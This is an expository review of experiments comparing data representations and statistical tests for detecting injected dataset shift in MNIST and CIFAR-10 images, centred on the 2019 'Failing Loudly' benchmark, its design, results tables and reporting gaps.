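# Which pairings of data representation and statistical test detect injected dataset shift: the comparative experiments

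## What these experiments compare

Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to develop a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in use. Shift detection is the attempt to notice such a difference, usually without the correct labels for the new data. For example, suppose developers validated an image classifier on several thousand labelled photographs, and 200 unlabelled images arrived this week. Shift detection tries to determine whether the new images come from the same distribution as the validation images. If they don't, the accuracy measured at validation may no longer hold, and developers can't check it directly because they need labels to compute an error rate.

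*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives a medical example. A clinic trains a pneumonia detector in August on the previous year's chest X-rays, of which 0.1% show the disease. For several months the detector flags about 0.1% of patients, but in January it flags 5%. Even before doctors confirm any diagnoses, the clinic knows that the X-rays must have changed, because the detector has not.

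The *source* is the data used to build and validate the model, and the *target* is the later data suspected of having shifted. A *two-sample test* uses a sample from each to assess whether both could have come from the same distribution. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) sets out the procedure. The *null hypothesis* is that the two distributions are the same. The analyst fixes a *significance level* α, usually 5%, and computes a statistic, a single number that is large when the samples differ. The *p-value* is the probability of a statistic at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. If the p-value is below α, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis, which in monitoring triggers an alarm.

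One common way to get the p-value is to pool the source images with the 200 new ones, split them at random into two groups of the original sizes, recompute the statistic, and repeat. If 30 of 1,000 random splits give a statistic at least as large as the original, the p-value is about 0.03 and a test at the 5% level flags a shift. If 200 splits do, the p-value is about 0.2, which is too high to flag one.

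One such verdict reveals little about how good the test is, so researchers repeat the experiment many times and measure two rates. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of runs without a shift in which the test rejects, and it should not exceed α. The *detection rate*, which statisticians call power, is the share of runs with a shift in which the test rejects. Both rates are needed because a test that always rejects would detect every shift. Choosing α limits false alarms but does not limit missed shifts in the same way, because smaller changes take more examples to detect. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) point out in *One or two things we know about concept drift* that 100 examples may be enough to reveal one change while 10,000 are too few to reveal a smaller one. If a test raises no alarm over 200 images, that is therefore weak evidence that no shift has occurred.

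### Label shift also moves the inputs

X is the input and Y is its label. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays fixed. For example, a clinic might see a different mix of X-rays, but a given X-ray is as likely to indicate pneumonia as before. Under *label shift*, the class frequencies P(Y) change while P(X|Y) stays fixed, as when pneumonia becomes more common in winter but a lung with pneumonia looks the same as in summer. Lipton and colleagues argue that label shift suits diagnosis, where the disease causes the symptoms. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) complain in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* that the literature has many names for label shift, including prior probability shift, target shift and class-prior change.

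The name "label shift" suggests that the inputs stay as they were. They usually do not. By the law of total probability,

P(X) = Σ P(X | Y = y) P(Y = y),

where the sum runs over the classes y. Label shift holds the first factor fixed and changes the second, so the total generally changes too. Suppose a certain shadow appears on 80% of X-rays with pneumonia and on 10% of those without. At a prevalence of 0.1%, about 10% of all X-rays show the shadow. At 5%, the figure is 13.5%. With two classes, the change in P(X) is the change in prevalence multiplied by the difference between the two classes' input distributions, and it vanishes only if the classes look exactly alike. With more classes the changes can also cancel, for instance if one class's images look like a mixture of two others. Outside such cases a test that sees nothing but inputs can in principle detect label shift, given enough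 of them.

Removing members of a class changes P(X) as well as P(Y), but some papers describe this kind of shift as leaving P(X) unchanged. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021), in *Ensembling Shift Detectors*, write that prior shift "assumes unchanged feature distribution" and conclude that a classifier trained to tell source from target is not meant to find it, yet they create their own prior shifts by removing members of a class. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) describes shifts that remove a class as changing P(Y) "rather than P(X)", then reports that tests on the inputs detect them through an indirect effect, although the change in P(X) follows directly from the sum above.

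If P(X) stayed fixed while P(Y) changed, then P(Y|X) would have to change, and this would no longer be label shift. According to *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023), such a pure change in the relation between input and label cannot be identified from unlabelled data, although label shift can. When a test uses only inputs, an alarm does not show which kind of shift caused it.

### What a representation gains and what it can destroy

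A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers. Classical tests such as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test, which measures the widest gap between two cumulative distributions, work well only on one number at a time, as Lopez-Paz and Oquab note. An analyst can run a separate test on each of the 3,072 numbers, but every test adds a chance of a false alarm. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the significance level, here 0.05, by the number of tests, so at least one p-value must be below about 0.000016 to detect shift. If the analyst tests a classifier's ten class probabilities instead, the threshold is 0.005.

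Kernel tests avoid the multiplication by comparing all dimensions jointly. The best known uses the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which is small when examples from different samples are about as similar as examples from the same sample. The error in estimating the MMD does not depend on the dimension, but the chance of telling a small MMD from zero does. In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) explained that confusing the two had led many researchers to once believe that high dimension did not affect such tests.

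Reddi and colleagues also objected to how earlier simulations had scaled the problem with dimension. Suppose the source is a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, centred at the origin, and the target is the same Gaussian shifted. If the target shifts by 1 along every axis, the evidence for a difference grows with d, and a test may seem unaffected by dimension because the problem keeps getting easier. If the target shifts by 1 along a single axis, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how distinguishable two distributions are, stays constant, and each added dimension adds only noise. In this second setting, the kernel test lost power as d grew, at every kernel width they tried. They reported a polynomial rate of decline, whereas Lipton and colleagues, citing the same work, describe testing as "exponentially" harder. Reddi and colleagues left a full formal treatment to others,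 and *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) still called the behaviour of these tests in high dimensions largely unexplored.

An image shift that changes every pixel, such as heavy noise, is closer to the Gaussian cloud that moves along every axis, and raw pixels may be enough to detect it. A shift confined to a few features is closer to the other Gaussian case, where an analyst has the most to gain from a *representation*, a shorter description of each input computed before the test. This may be a handful of linear combinations of pixels, the compressed code of a neural network, or the output of the deployed classifier. The experiments compare *pairs*, each consisting of a representation and a test.

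For label shift, Lipton and colleagues prove that the classifier's output is enough to detect the shift. The output depends only on the image, so each true class produces predictions in the same proportions before and after the shift. The class frequencies therefore differ between source and target exactly when the frequencies of predicted classes differ, provided that every class in the target occurs in the source and that the classifier's confusion matrix, the table of predicted against true classes, is invertible. Roughly, invertibility means that the classifier responds to each class in a different way. Under these conditions, a test on the classifier's ten output numbers for each image, or even on the predicted class alone, can detect any label shift if the sample is large enough.

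If the representations of two image samples come from different distributions, so do the images. Outside label shift, the converse is not guaranteed, because many images can map to the same representation. For example, a shape classifier might give identical probabilities for a small square and a large one. If every square in the target is large, the inputs have changed but the outputs have not, so no test on the outputs can detect the change at any sample size. Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021) found this problem with synthetic shapes in *Failing Conceptually*, and suggest that a trained classifier tends to keep little information beyond what its task requires.

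How much this matters is an empirical question. In *Failing Loudly*, the first broad comparison on images, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) concede that it is trivial to construct cases in which the inputs shift but the code does not, but they speculate that such cases are very rare unless an adversary designs them. The shape example needs no adversary, only a property of the image that the classifier has no reason to record.

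### Why researchers inject the shifts

Theory cannot settle which pair is best. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) argue in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* that no test can guarantee a high detection rate at a fixed sample size against every possible shift. For example, the target could be a distribution that picks at random from a fixed pool of 40,000 images drawn from the source. The two distributions differ because the target can never produce an image outside the pool. But more than half the time, 200 draws from the target contain no repeated image and are then indistinguishable from 200 fresh draws from the source. A larger pool makes detection even rarer. Every detection rate is therefore measured against a particular kind of difference, which someone has to choose.

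To inject a shift, the experimenter splits one dataset at random, leaves one part alone and alters the other (the target) by adding noise, rotating images or removing a class. The experimenter then knows whether a shift is present, and so whether each alarm is right or wrong. Leaving both parts alone measures the false-alarm rate. The experimenter can also separately vary how strong the alteration is, what fraction of the target it affects (written δ), and how many target examples the test receives. If a pairing of representation and test detects a rotation of every image but misses the same rotation of one image in ten, the difference is due to δ.

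Natural data rarely allow this. González and colleagues describe the same difficulty in quantification, a neighbouring field that estimates class frequencies in unlabelled data. The usual protocol there varies the frequency of a class from 0% to 100% in fixed steps, and critics call many of the resulting shifts implausible. Researchers could instead split time-stamped data into periods and let the frequencies change naturally, but few do so because suitable datasets are scarce and expensive, yield few test samples, and sometimes change too little to test a method well.

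Injected shifts do not, however, show how often similar shifts occur in practice. A ranking averaged over noise, rotations and missing classes depends on how many of each the experimenters included, and a deployed model may encounter a different mixture or another kind of shift entirely. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) describes a product developed on varied patients and scanners but then used mostly in hospitals with poorer images, or where some ethnic groups are over-represented. Several things may change at once in such cases. A clearer example is the re-collected version of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Its makers followed the original protocol and matched the class frequencies, without adding noise or dropping a class, yet most classifiers lose 6 to 10 percentage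 points of accuracy on it, according to *When to Trust a PFN* (2026). A representation and test that together detect injected noise at a high rate may still miss a change like this.

Detecting a shift also does not show that it is harmful. Rabanser and colleagues observe that distributions shift constantly in practice and that many of these shifts are benign, so a pair with an excellent detection rate may raise alarms that require no action.

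### The position before the first broad comparison

By 2018 the main methods existed, but each had been tested mostly on its own problems. Gretton and colleagues published the MMD test in 2012. In its standard form, its computing time grows with the square of the sample size. In 2016 Lopez-Paz and Oquab revived an older idea, the *domain-classifier test* (C2ST), which trains a classifier to tell source from target on part of the data, then checks whether it beats chance on the rest. The classifier learns its own representation, but the examples used to train it cannot be used for the test. In their experiments, with 216 held-out examples, a C2ST using a small neural network distinguished conference papers on Bayesian methods from papers on deep learning in every run, while the standard MMD test did so in 91% of runs. Both tests almost always detected the difference between two groups of facial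 expressions.

Lipton and colleagues introduced *black-box shift detection* in 2018 and tested it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They removed a share of the fives from one of the two datasets being compared (a *knock-out* shift) and ran a KS test on the outputs of a small digit classifier. Without a shift, the false alarm rate stayed at the chosen level. With half the fives removed, the test detected the change more often than a kernel test on the raw images, and nearly as often as an idealised test that used the true labels. Training the classifier for longer raised the detection rate further. The experiment used only one dataset and a label shift, which is the case the method's proof covers, so it did not show whether a test on classifier outputs would also detect noise or rotation.

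There was no agreed practice for detecting shift in images in general. Rabanser and colleagues called the choice of two-sample test for high-dimensional data an open question. They noted that the data-validation tools shipped with TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, compared only summary statistics of source and target data. No one had yet characterised how well domain classifiers detect shift in data that complex.

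## The 2019 image benchmark: how it was built

Rabanser and colleagues presented their benchmark in December 2019 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They formed 14 pairs from eight representations and four tests, and injected ten kinds of shift into two image collections. They counted how often each pair detected a shift as the number of target images grew from 10 to 10,000. They ran every pair on the same shifted images, so differences in detection rate reflect the pairs rather than the data.

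### The data and a single run

MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs, each represented by 3,072 numbers. Both have ten classes. Rabanser and colleagues shuffled each collection and split it into a training set (50,000 images for MNIST, 40,000 for CIFAR-10), a validation set of 10,000 and a test set of 10,000.

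The benchmark used the training set only to fit the representations, for example to train the classifier whose outputs a test would later examine. The validation set served as the source, and the test set, with a shift injected, served as the target. Using training images as the source could have caused false alarms, because a neural network is usually more confident on the images it was trained on than on new ones, and a test on its outputs could detect that difference even without any shift.

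In each run, Rabanser and colleagues injected a shift into the test set, drew some number of images from it, converted these and the validation images into the chosen representation, and applied the test at a significance level of 5%. They called the detection rate "detection accuracy", and a NeurIPS reviewer had to ask how they obtained it. The name is misleading because the rate covers only the simulated shifts. The team checked for false alarms separately, using comparisons without a shift.

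### Eight representations

The baseline is the raw pixels, with no compression at all. Four of the other representations reduce each image to 32 numbers.

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the direction along which the training images vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary next most, and so on. The benchmark represents each image by its coordinates along the first 32 directions. On CIFAR-10, these directions account for roughly 80% of the variance. A change confined to the other 3,040 directions does not affect the 32 coordinates.

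*Sparse random projection* (SRP) needs no training images. If X is a table with one image of D numbers per row, the compressed table is XR, where R is a random matrix with D rows and K = 32 columns. Each entry of R takes one of three values:

- +√(v/K) with probability 1/(2v)
- 0 with probability 1 − 1/v
- −√(v/K) with probability 1/(2v)

The paper gives v = 1/√D, which cannot be right because for MNIST, where √D is 28, the positive value would have a probability of 14 and zero a probability of −27. The standard form sets v = √D. For MNIST, about one entry in 28 is then non-zero, so each of the 32 outputs combines about 28 of the 784 pixels, adding some and subtracting others. For CIFAR-10, each output combines about 55 of the 3,072 input values. Since 1/√D is the share of non-zero entries, the paper probably printed the inverse of v by mistake. The factor √(v/K) gives the squared entries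 a mean of 1/K, so projection preserves an image's squared length on average.

An *autoencoder* is a neural network made of an encoder φ, which turns an image into a short code, and a decoder ψ, which rebuilds the image from that code. Training minimises the squared difference between the image and its reconstruction, ‖X − ψ(φ(X))‖². The TAE representation is the 32-number code from a trained autoencoder. UAE uses the same architecture (three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer) but leaves the weights at their random starting values. It is therefore another kind of random projection, but a non-linear one whose convolutional layers combine neighbouring pixels.

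For BBSDs, Rabanser and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, on the labelled training set and took its ten class probabilities for each image. BBSDh keeps only the class with the highest probability. If the probability of "cat" falls from 0.95 to 0.6 on many images, only BBSDs changes. Both methods need little extra computation in practice, because a deployed classifier already produces these outputs.

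The domain classifier is also a ResNet-18. It trains on half of the source and target samples, leaving the other half for the test. It therefore has far less training data than the label classifier or the trained autoencoder. With 100 target images, it trains on 50 of them, whereas the other networks train on 40,000 or 50,000 source images. Kübler, Stimper and colleagues (2022), who reran the benchmark with newer tests in *AutoML Two-Sample Test*, also point out that the domain classifier starts from raw images and never uses the large training set.

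Every network was trained using stochastic gradient descent with momentum, batches of 128 images, and 200 epochs (passes through the data) with early stopping. The paper doesn't give the learning rate or the widths of the autoencoder's layers.

### Four tests

Suppose there are m source images and n target images. When the representation is a single number, let F_p(z) be the share of source images with a value of at most z, and F_q(z) the same share for the target. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the widest gap between them:

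Z = sup_z |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|

For a representation with K numbers, *KS with Bonferroni* rejects if the smallest of the K p-values is below α/K. That threshold is about 0.000064 for raw MNIST pixels and 0.0016 for the 32-number codes. The correction is valid however the numbers depend on one another, because the chance of at least one false alarm in K tests cannot exceed the sum of the tests' individual chances, which is at most K × α/K = α. When the numbers are correlated, as neighbouring pixels are, the true false-alarm rate can be well below α, which lowers the detection rate. Rabanser and colleagues rejected less conservative ways to combine p-values because these typically require assumptions about the dependence.

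KS with Bonferroni also takes each number alone. If two numbers keep their own distributions but begin to rise and fall together, none of the K gaps changes. MMD can respond to such a change because it compares whole vectors. Its estimate is

MMD² = [1/(m(m−1))] Σ κ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n−1))] Σ κ(x′ᵢ, x′ⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σ κ(xᵢ, x′ⱼ)

where x stands for source images, x′ for target images, and the first two sums leave out the pairs with i = j. The *kernel* κ measures similarity. It is 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 with distance. The formula therefore adds the average similarity within the source to that within the target, and subtracts twice the average similarity across the two.

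The benchmark uses a squared-exponential kernel, κ(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), and sets σ to the median distance between images in the pooled sample. As printed, this formula makes the result depend on units, because two images at the median distance have a similarity of e^(−σ). For class probabilities, this similarity is at least 0.24, since no two images can be more than √2 apart. For a code with a median distance of 10, it is about 0.00005, and the test statistic depends almost entirely on the few closest pairs. The more common kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)), gives 0.61 in both cases. Anyone who rebuilds the kernel tests has to choose between the two forms, and the choice may affect how the representations rank.

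The p-value comes from the random re-splitting of the pooled sample described earlier. Rabanser and colleagues do not report the number of re-splits, but *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, which reproduced three of the pairs, used 1,000. Because the computation MMD requires grows with the square of the sample size, they limited the kernel tests to 1,000 target images.

BBSDh yields one predicted class per image, and here the benchmark uses *Pearson's chi-squared test*. The analyst makes a table with two rows, source and target, and one column for each of the C classes. If O is the observed count in a cell and E the count expected when both rows have the same class frequencies, the statistic is

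X² = Σ (O − E)²/E

where the sum runs over all 2C cells and E is the row total times the column total, divided by the grand total. Without a shift, X² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom. For example, suppose the classifier labels 20 of 200 source images as zeros and none of 200 target images. The expected count is 10 in each row, and these two cells alone contribute (20 − 10)²/10 + (0 − 10)²/10 = 20. With ten classes the 5% threshold is 16.9, so the test rejects.

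The benchmark applies a *binomial test* to the domain classifier's accuracy. If source and target have the same distribution, the classifier can only guess, and its number of correct answers on N held-out images follows a binomial distribution with success probability 0.5. With 100 held-out images, 61 correct answers give a p-value of 0.035 and 60 give 0.057, so the classifier must get at least 61 right to show a shift at the 0.05 level. Rabanser and colleagues state the alternative as "accuracy differs from 0.5", so 39 correct answers would also count as a shift. The usual version, described by Kübler and colleagues, rejects only when accuracy is significantly above chance, and 59 correct answers would then be enough.

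The table shows which tests go with which representations.

| Representation | Numbers per image | Data used for fitting | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 784 (MNIST), 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | None | KS with Bonferroni; MMD |
| PCA | 32 | Training images | KS with Bonferroni; MMD |
| SRP | 32 | None | KS with Bonferroni; MMD |
| UAE | 32 | None | KS with Bonferroni; MMD |
| TAE | 32 | Training images | KS with Bonferroni; MMD |
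| BBSDs | 10 | Training images and labels | KS with Bonferroni; MMD |
| BBSDh | 1 (predicted class) | Training images and labels | Chi-squared |
| Domain classifier | 1 (source or target) | Half of the source and target samples | Binomial |

### Ten injected shifts

Rabanser and colleagues applied each shift at δ = 10%, 50% and 100%. What δ measures depends on the shift.

| Shift | Alteration to the target | What δ sets |
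|---|---|---|
| Small noise | Gaussian noise, standard deviation 1 | Share of images altered |
| Medium noise | Gaussian noise, standard deviation 10 | Share of images altered |
| Large noise | Gaussian noise, standard deviation 100 | Share of images altered |
| Small image shift | Rotation 10°, translation 5%, zoom 10% | Share of images altered |
| Medium image shift | Rotation 40°, translation 20%, zoom 20% | Share of images altered |
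| Large image shift | Rotation 90°, translation 40%, zoom 40% | Share of images altered |
| Adversarial | Fast gradient sign method | Share of images altered |
| Knock-out | Removal of images from class 0 | Share of class 0 removed |
| Medium image shift with knock-out | Medium image shift on half the images, plus removal from class 0 | Share of class 0 removed |
| Only class 0 with medium image shift | Removal of every other class, plus medium image shift | Share of images transformed |

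The image shifts combine random rotations, translations along both axes and zooming in. The paper does not give the distribution of the random values, but the figures in the table seem to be upper limits. A 5% translation moves an MNIST digit a little over one pixel, and a 40% translation moves it about 11 pixels, which can push part of the digit out of the frame.

An *adversarial image* is one with a small alteration designed to make a classifier fail. The fast gradient sign method computes how the classifier's loss changes with each pixel, then moves every pixel by a fixed amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

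x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

The paper does not report ε or which network was attacked. If it was the ResNet-18 that BBSDs uses, the attack targeted the same outputs that BBSDs tests, which would favour BBSDs on this shift.

At δ = 10%, the noise shift alters one target image in ten, while the knock-out shift removes one *class 0* image in ten, or about one target image in a hundred. The knock-out lowers the frequency of class 0 only from 10% to 9.1% at δ = 10%, and to 5.3% at δ = 50%. A detection rate for "10% affected" therefore averages over changes of very different sizes.

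The two combined shifts have the opposite problem, because part of the change stays in place at every δ. With the knock-out combination, half the images undergo the medium image shift even when δ is 10%. With the class 0 combination, the target always lacks nine of the ten classes. The paper groups both as large shifts by intensity. A test set of 10,000 images contains only about 1,000 from any one class, so the class 0 combination's result for 10,000 target images must come from about 1,000 images, unless the experimenters repeated some.

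Besides the ten shifts above, Rabanser and colleagues ran a few comparisons without an injected alteration. They tested the official training and test splits of MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and SVHN (house numbers), which should show no shift. They also compared MNIST with USPS, another set of handwritten digits, using 1,000 images in each part. For COIL-100, a set of 100 objects photographed from all sides, the source contained the views from 0° to 175° and the target those from 180° to 355°.

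### How many runs stand behind each rate

The target sample sizes are 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000 and 10,000. At each size, ten shifts at three values of δ give 30 settings per image collection. Rabanser and colleagues ran each setting on five random splits, so each pair has 150 runs per size on MNIST and 150 on CIFAR-10. Kübler and colleagues report 33 settings per collection, but the shifts they list also give 30.

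The detection rate for a single shift is an average over 30 runs, covering both collections, all three values of δ and the five splits, so each run accounts for 3.3 percentage points. Because the rate combines both collections, 50% could mean that a pair detects the shift half the time on each, or always on MNIST and never on CIFAR-10. Another NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Rabanser and colleagues called this averaging "a bit odd" and found some of the experimental details hard to understand.

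Rabanser and colleagues used the same training images in all five splits and changed only how the other 20,000 images were divided between validation and test. The runs therefore do not show how much a detection rate would change if the classifier or the autoencoder were trained on different images. At a sample size of 10,000, the runs are also not independent, because each divides the same 20,000 images.

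### The source sample and the pixel scale

The paper gives the number of target images in each test but not the number of source images, which affects how to read every sample size in the results. The smallest gap at which a KS test rejects is proportional to √((m + n)/(mn)), where m and n are the two sample sizes. This factor is 0.141 with 100 target images and 100 source images. With 100 target images and all 10,000 validation images, it is 0.100, about the same as with 200 images on each side. If the source sample shrank along with the target sample, a monitor with a large stored source sample would need only about half as many target images as the benchmark suggests. If the source sample stayed at, for example, 1,000 images, the results for 10,000 target images would understate how well a test detects shift with 10,000 images on each side.

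Two features of the design suggest that the source sample was not always the full 10,000 images. First, the binomial test assumes that guessing gives 50% accuracy, which requires roughly equal numbers of source and target images. With 5,000 held-out source images and 50 target images, a classifier that labeled every image "source" would be right 99% of the time, and the test would indicate a shift even if there were none. Second, the kernel tests were limited to 1,000 target images. With 10,000 source images, even a run with 10 target images would involve a matrix of 100 million similarities, so that limit would save relatively little computation. Kübler and colleagues used equal numbers of source and target images throughout their rerun, but the original experiment may have differed. Rabanser and colleagues published their code, where the exact sample sizes can be checked.

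The noise levels are also underspecified, since standard deviations of 1, 10 and 100 mean little without a pixel scale. Image files usually store intensities from 0 to 255, but neural networks often receive them rescaled to between 0 and 1. On the 0 to 255 scale, a standard deviation of 1 is 0.4% of the range, which is invisible to the eye, and 100 is 39%. On the 0 to 1 scale, even the "small" noise would obscure the image. The benchmark almost certainly used the 0 to 255 scale, because KS with Bonferroni on BBSDs detected small noise in only 10% of runs with 10,000 images.

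A test on raw pixels can easily detect noise that is invisible to the eye. Many pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are black in every digit. If every target image has noise of any size, about half the target values at such a pixel are above zero while all the source values are zero, which gives a KS gap of about 0.5. Rounding the noisy values to whole intensities would shrink that gap for the smallest noise level, but the experimenters do not mention in the paper whether they rounded.

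Despite these gaps in the description, *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* came close to the published detection rates for the three pairs it rebuilt: KS on raw pixels, KS on SRP, and MMD. The average absolute difference for each pair was between 0.03 and 0.053. The two largest differences were both for KS on SRP, where the reproduced rate was about 0.14 lower with 10 target images and with 1,000. The KS test has only a few possible p-values with 10 images, which could explain the first difference, but the one at 1,000 images remains unexplained.

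## What the 2019 benchmark found

Rabanser and colleagues found that the best pair overall was the KS test with Bonferroni correction on the deployed classifier's class probabilities (BBSDs). With 1,000 target images, it detected the shift in 70% of the shifted runs. MMD on the code of an untrained autoencoder (UAE) came second with 61%. Both tests on raw pixels reached about 55%, the domain classifier 51%, and the chi-squared test on predicted classes (BBSDh) 46%.

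The table gives the detection rate of all 14 pairs, in percent, for each number of target images. Each rate is an average over the ten shifts, the three values of δ and both image collections.

| Representation | Test | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | KS | 3 | 15 | 26 | 36 | 41 | 47 | 54 | 72 |
| PCA | KS | 11 | 15 | 30 | 36 | 41 | 46 | 54 | 63 |
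| SRP | KS | 15 | 15 | 23 | 27 | 34 | 42 | 55 | 68 |
| UAE | KS | 12 | 16 | 27 | 33 | 41 | 49 | 56 | 77 |
| TAE | KS | 18 | 23 | 31 | 38 | 43 | 47 | 55 | 69 |
| BBSDs | KS | 19 | 28 | 47 | 47 | 51 | 65 | 70 | 79 |
| BBSDh | Chi-squared | 3 | 7 | 12 | 22 | 22 | 40 | 46 | 57 |
| Domain classifier | Binomial | 1 | 3 | 11 | 21 | 28 | 42 | 51 | 67 |
| Raw pixels | MMD | 14 | 15 | 22 | 28 | 32 | 44 | 55 | – |
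| PCA | MMD | 15 | 18 | 33 | 38 | 40 | 46 | 55 | – |
| SRP | MMD | 12 | 18 | 23 | 31 | 31 | 44 | 54 | – |
| UAE | MMD | 20 | 27 | 40 | 43 | 45 | 53 | 61 | – |
| TAE | MMD | 18 | 26 | 37 | 38 | 45 | 52 | 59 | – |
| BBSDs | MMD | 16 | 20 | 25 | 35 | 35 | 47 | 50 | – |

BBSDs with KS reached 47% with 50 target images, while KS on raw pixels needed 500 to do the same. The lead shrank with more data. At 10,000 images, UAE with KS was two percentage points behind, and raw pixels were at 72%. The order below the top few pairs means little, because 11 of the 14 pairs lay between 46% and 56% at 1,000 images.

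Some of the lowest rates follow from the arithmetic of small samples. When the source and target samples have 10 images each, the domain classifier trains on five of each and must classify at least nine of the other ten correctly for a significant result. KS on raw pixels is similarly limited at this sample size. Its smallest possible p-value is about 0.000011, which requires every source value at some pixel to lie below every target value, or the reverse. The next smallest is about 0.0002, which is above the Bonferroni threshold for either image collection.

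The domain classifier has the lowest detection rate of all pairs up to 100 images, and BBSDh has the lowest from 200 images upwards. More data help the domain classifier because it has more images to train on and more to be tested on. BBSDh gains less because only changes in the predicted class affect it.

Training the autoencoder made little difference. With KS, the trained version (TAE) detected more shifts than the untrained one with up to 200 images, but with 10,000 it detected 69% and the untrained one 77%. This may be because learning to reconstruct ordinary digits and photographs does not require an encoder to preserve traces of unfamiliar alterations.

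### Results by kind of shift

The averages combine shifts that almost every pair detects with shifts that almost none does. For the best pair with each test, the detection rates in percent were:

| Shift | BBSDs, KS: 100 images | 1,000 | 10,000 | UAE, MMD: 100 images | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small noise | 3 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Medium noise | 13 | 23 | 37 | 3 | 30 |
| Large noise | 63 | 87 | 100 | 70 | 100 |
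| Small image shift | 30 | 70 | 93 | 30 | 63 |
| Medium image shift | 67 | 90 | 100 | 40 | 70 |
| Large image shift | 70 | 97 | 100 | 47 | 87 |
| Adversarial | 43 | 83 | 90 | 27 | 40 |
| Knock-out | 7 | 40 | 70 | 13 | 30 |
| Medium image shift with knock-out | 93 | 100 | 100 | 53 | 87 |
| Only class 0 with medium image shift | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

At 1,000 images, the ten rates in the two columns average 70% and 61%, which match the overall figures. At 100 images, the UAE rates average 39%, but the figure in the overall table is 43%. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

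Rabanser and colleagues list medium noise both among the "easily detectable" shifts and among those that are hard to detect even with many samples. It is hard to detect, since the detection rates were only 23% and 30% at 1,000 images, and 37% for BBSDs at 10,000.

BBSDs does best where the alteration changes the classifier's output. Rotating or moving an object lowers the classifier's confidence, and adversarial alterations are designed to increase its error. BBSDs with KS detects these shifts much better than UAE with MMD. When nine of the ten classes are removed, leaving only class 0, the probability of class 0 is low for about nine in ten source images and high for most target images, so 20 images were enough for BBSDs to detect the change in every run, while UAE with MMD needed 100.

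Noise gives the opposite result. A classifier that labels a photograph correctly usually gives nearly the same probabilities after every pixel changes by one part in 255. BBSDs detected small noise in 3 of 30 runs with 10,000 images, which is hard to distinguish from a false-alarm rate of 5%. Large noise changes the probabilities, but UAE detects it with fewer images. With 10 images, UAE with MMD detected large noise in 50% of runs, and BBSDs with KS detected it in 17%. UAE's random filters were not trained to suppress noise, so large noise probably passes into the code.

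The 2018 preprint of the paper supports this reading. In it, Rabanser and colleagues also reported the detection rate for each shift averaged over all representations. With 1,000 images, BBSDs, the best representation overall, detected small noise in 10% of runs and medium noise in 24%, below the averages of 19% and 31%. It detected small image shifts in 69% of runs, compared with an average of 38%.

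BBSDs detected the knock-out, a label shift, in only 40% of runs with 1,000 images, even though Lipton and colleagues proved that classifier outputs are sufficient for detecting this kind of shift. Their proof concerns large samples, and most of these knock-outs change the class frequencies very little. Adding a knock-out to the medium image shift seems to make detection easier (93% versus 67% with 100 images), but the comparison is uneven. The combination always has half of the images transformed, while the rate for the image shift alone includes runs with only 10% transformed.

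Averaging over MNIST and CIFAR-10 hides further differences. In the preprint's example of adversarial images on MNIST, tests on raw pixels and on both autoencoders' representations detected the shift with 10% of the images altered. The attack leaves traces that a person can see against MNIST's black backgrounds. For medium image shifts on CIFAR-10, BBSDs detected a shift with 10% of the images altered, while other representations needed a larger share.

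### Strength and affected fraction

Rabanser and colleagues also grouped the shifts by strength. The small group contains small noise, small image shifts and the knock-out. The medium group contains medium noise, medium image shifts and adversarial images. The large group contains the other four. The table gives the percentage rates for these groups and for the three values of δ.

| Runs included | BBSDs, KS: 20 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | UAE, MMD: 100 images | 1,000 |
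|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shifts | 0 | 14 | 40 | 54 | 14 | 33 |
| Medium shifts | 21 | 38 | 66 | 76 | 27 | 44 |
| Large shifts | 54 | 82 | 96 | 100 | 68 | 93 |
| δ = 10% | 15 | 25 | 54 | 66 | 26 | 44 |
| δ = 50% | 28 | 53 | 72 | 85 | 41 | 60 |
| δ = 100% | 41 | 64 | 84 | 86 | 53 | 78 |

BBSDs with KS exceeds a 50% detection rate with 20 images for large shifts, 500 for medium ones and 10,000 for small ones. Rabanser and colleagues call rates above 50% "better than chance", which is misleading. A test that ignored the data would reject at random in 5% of runs, so a rate of 30% is already well above chance, though too low to rely on.

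The strength labels refer to how heavily the experimenters altered the data, and they are only loosely related to how often a shift was detected. With 1,000 images, BBSDs detected small image shifts 70% of the time but medium noise only 23% of the time.

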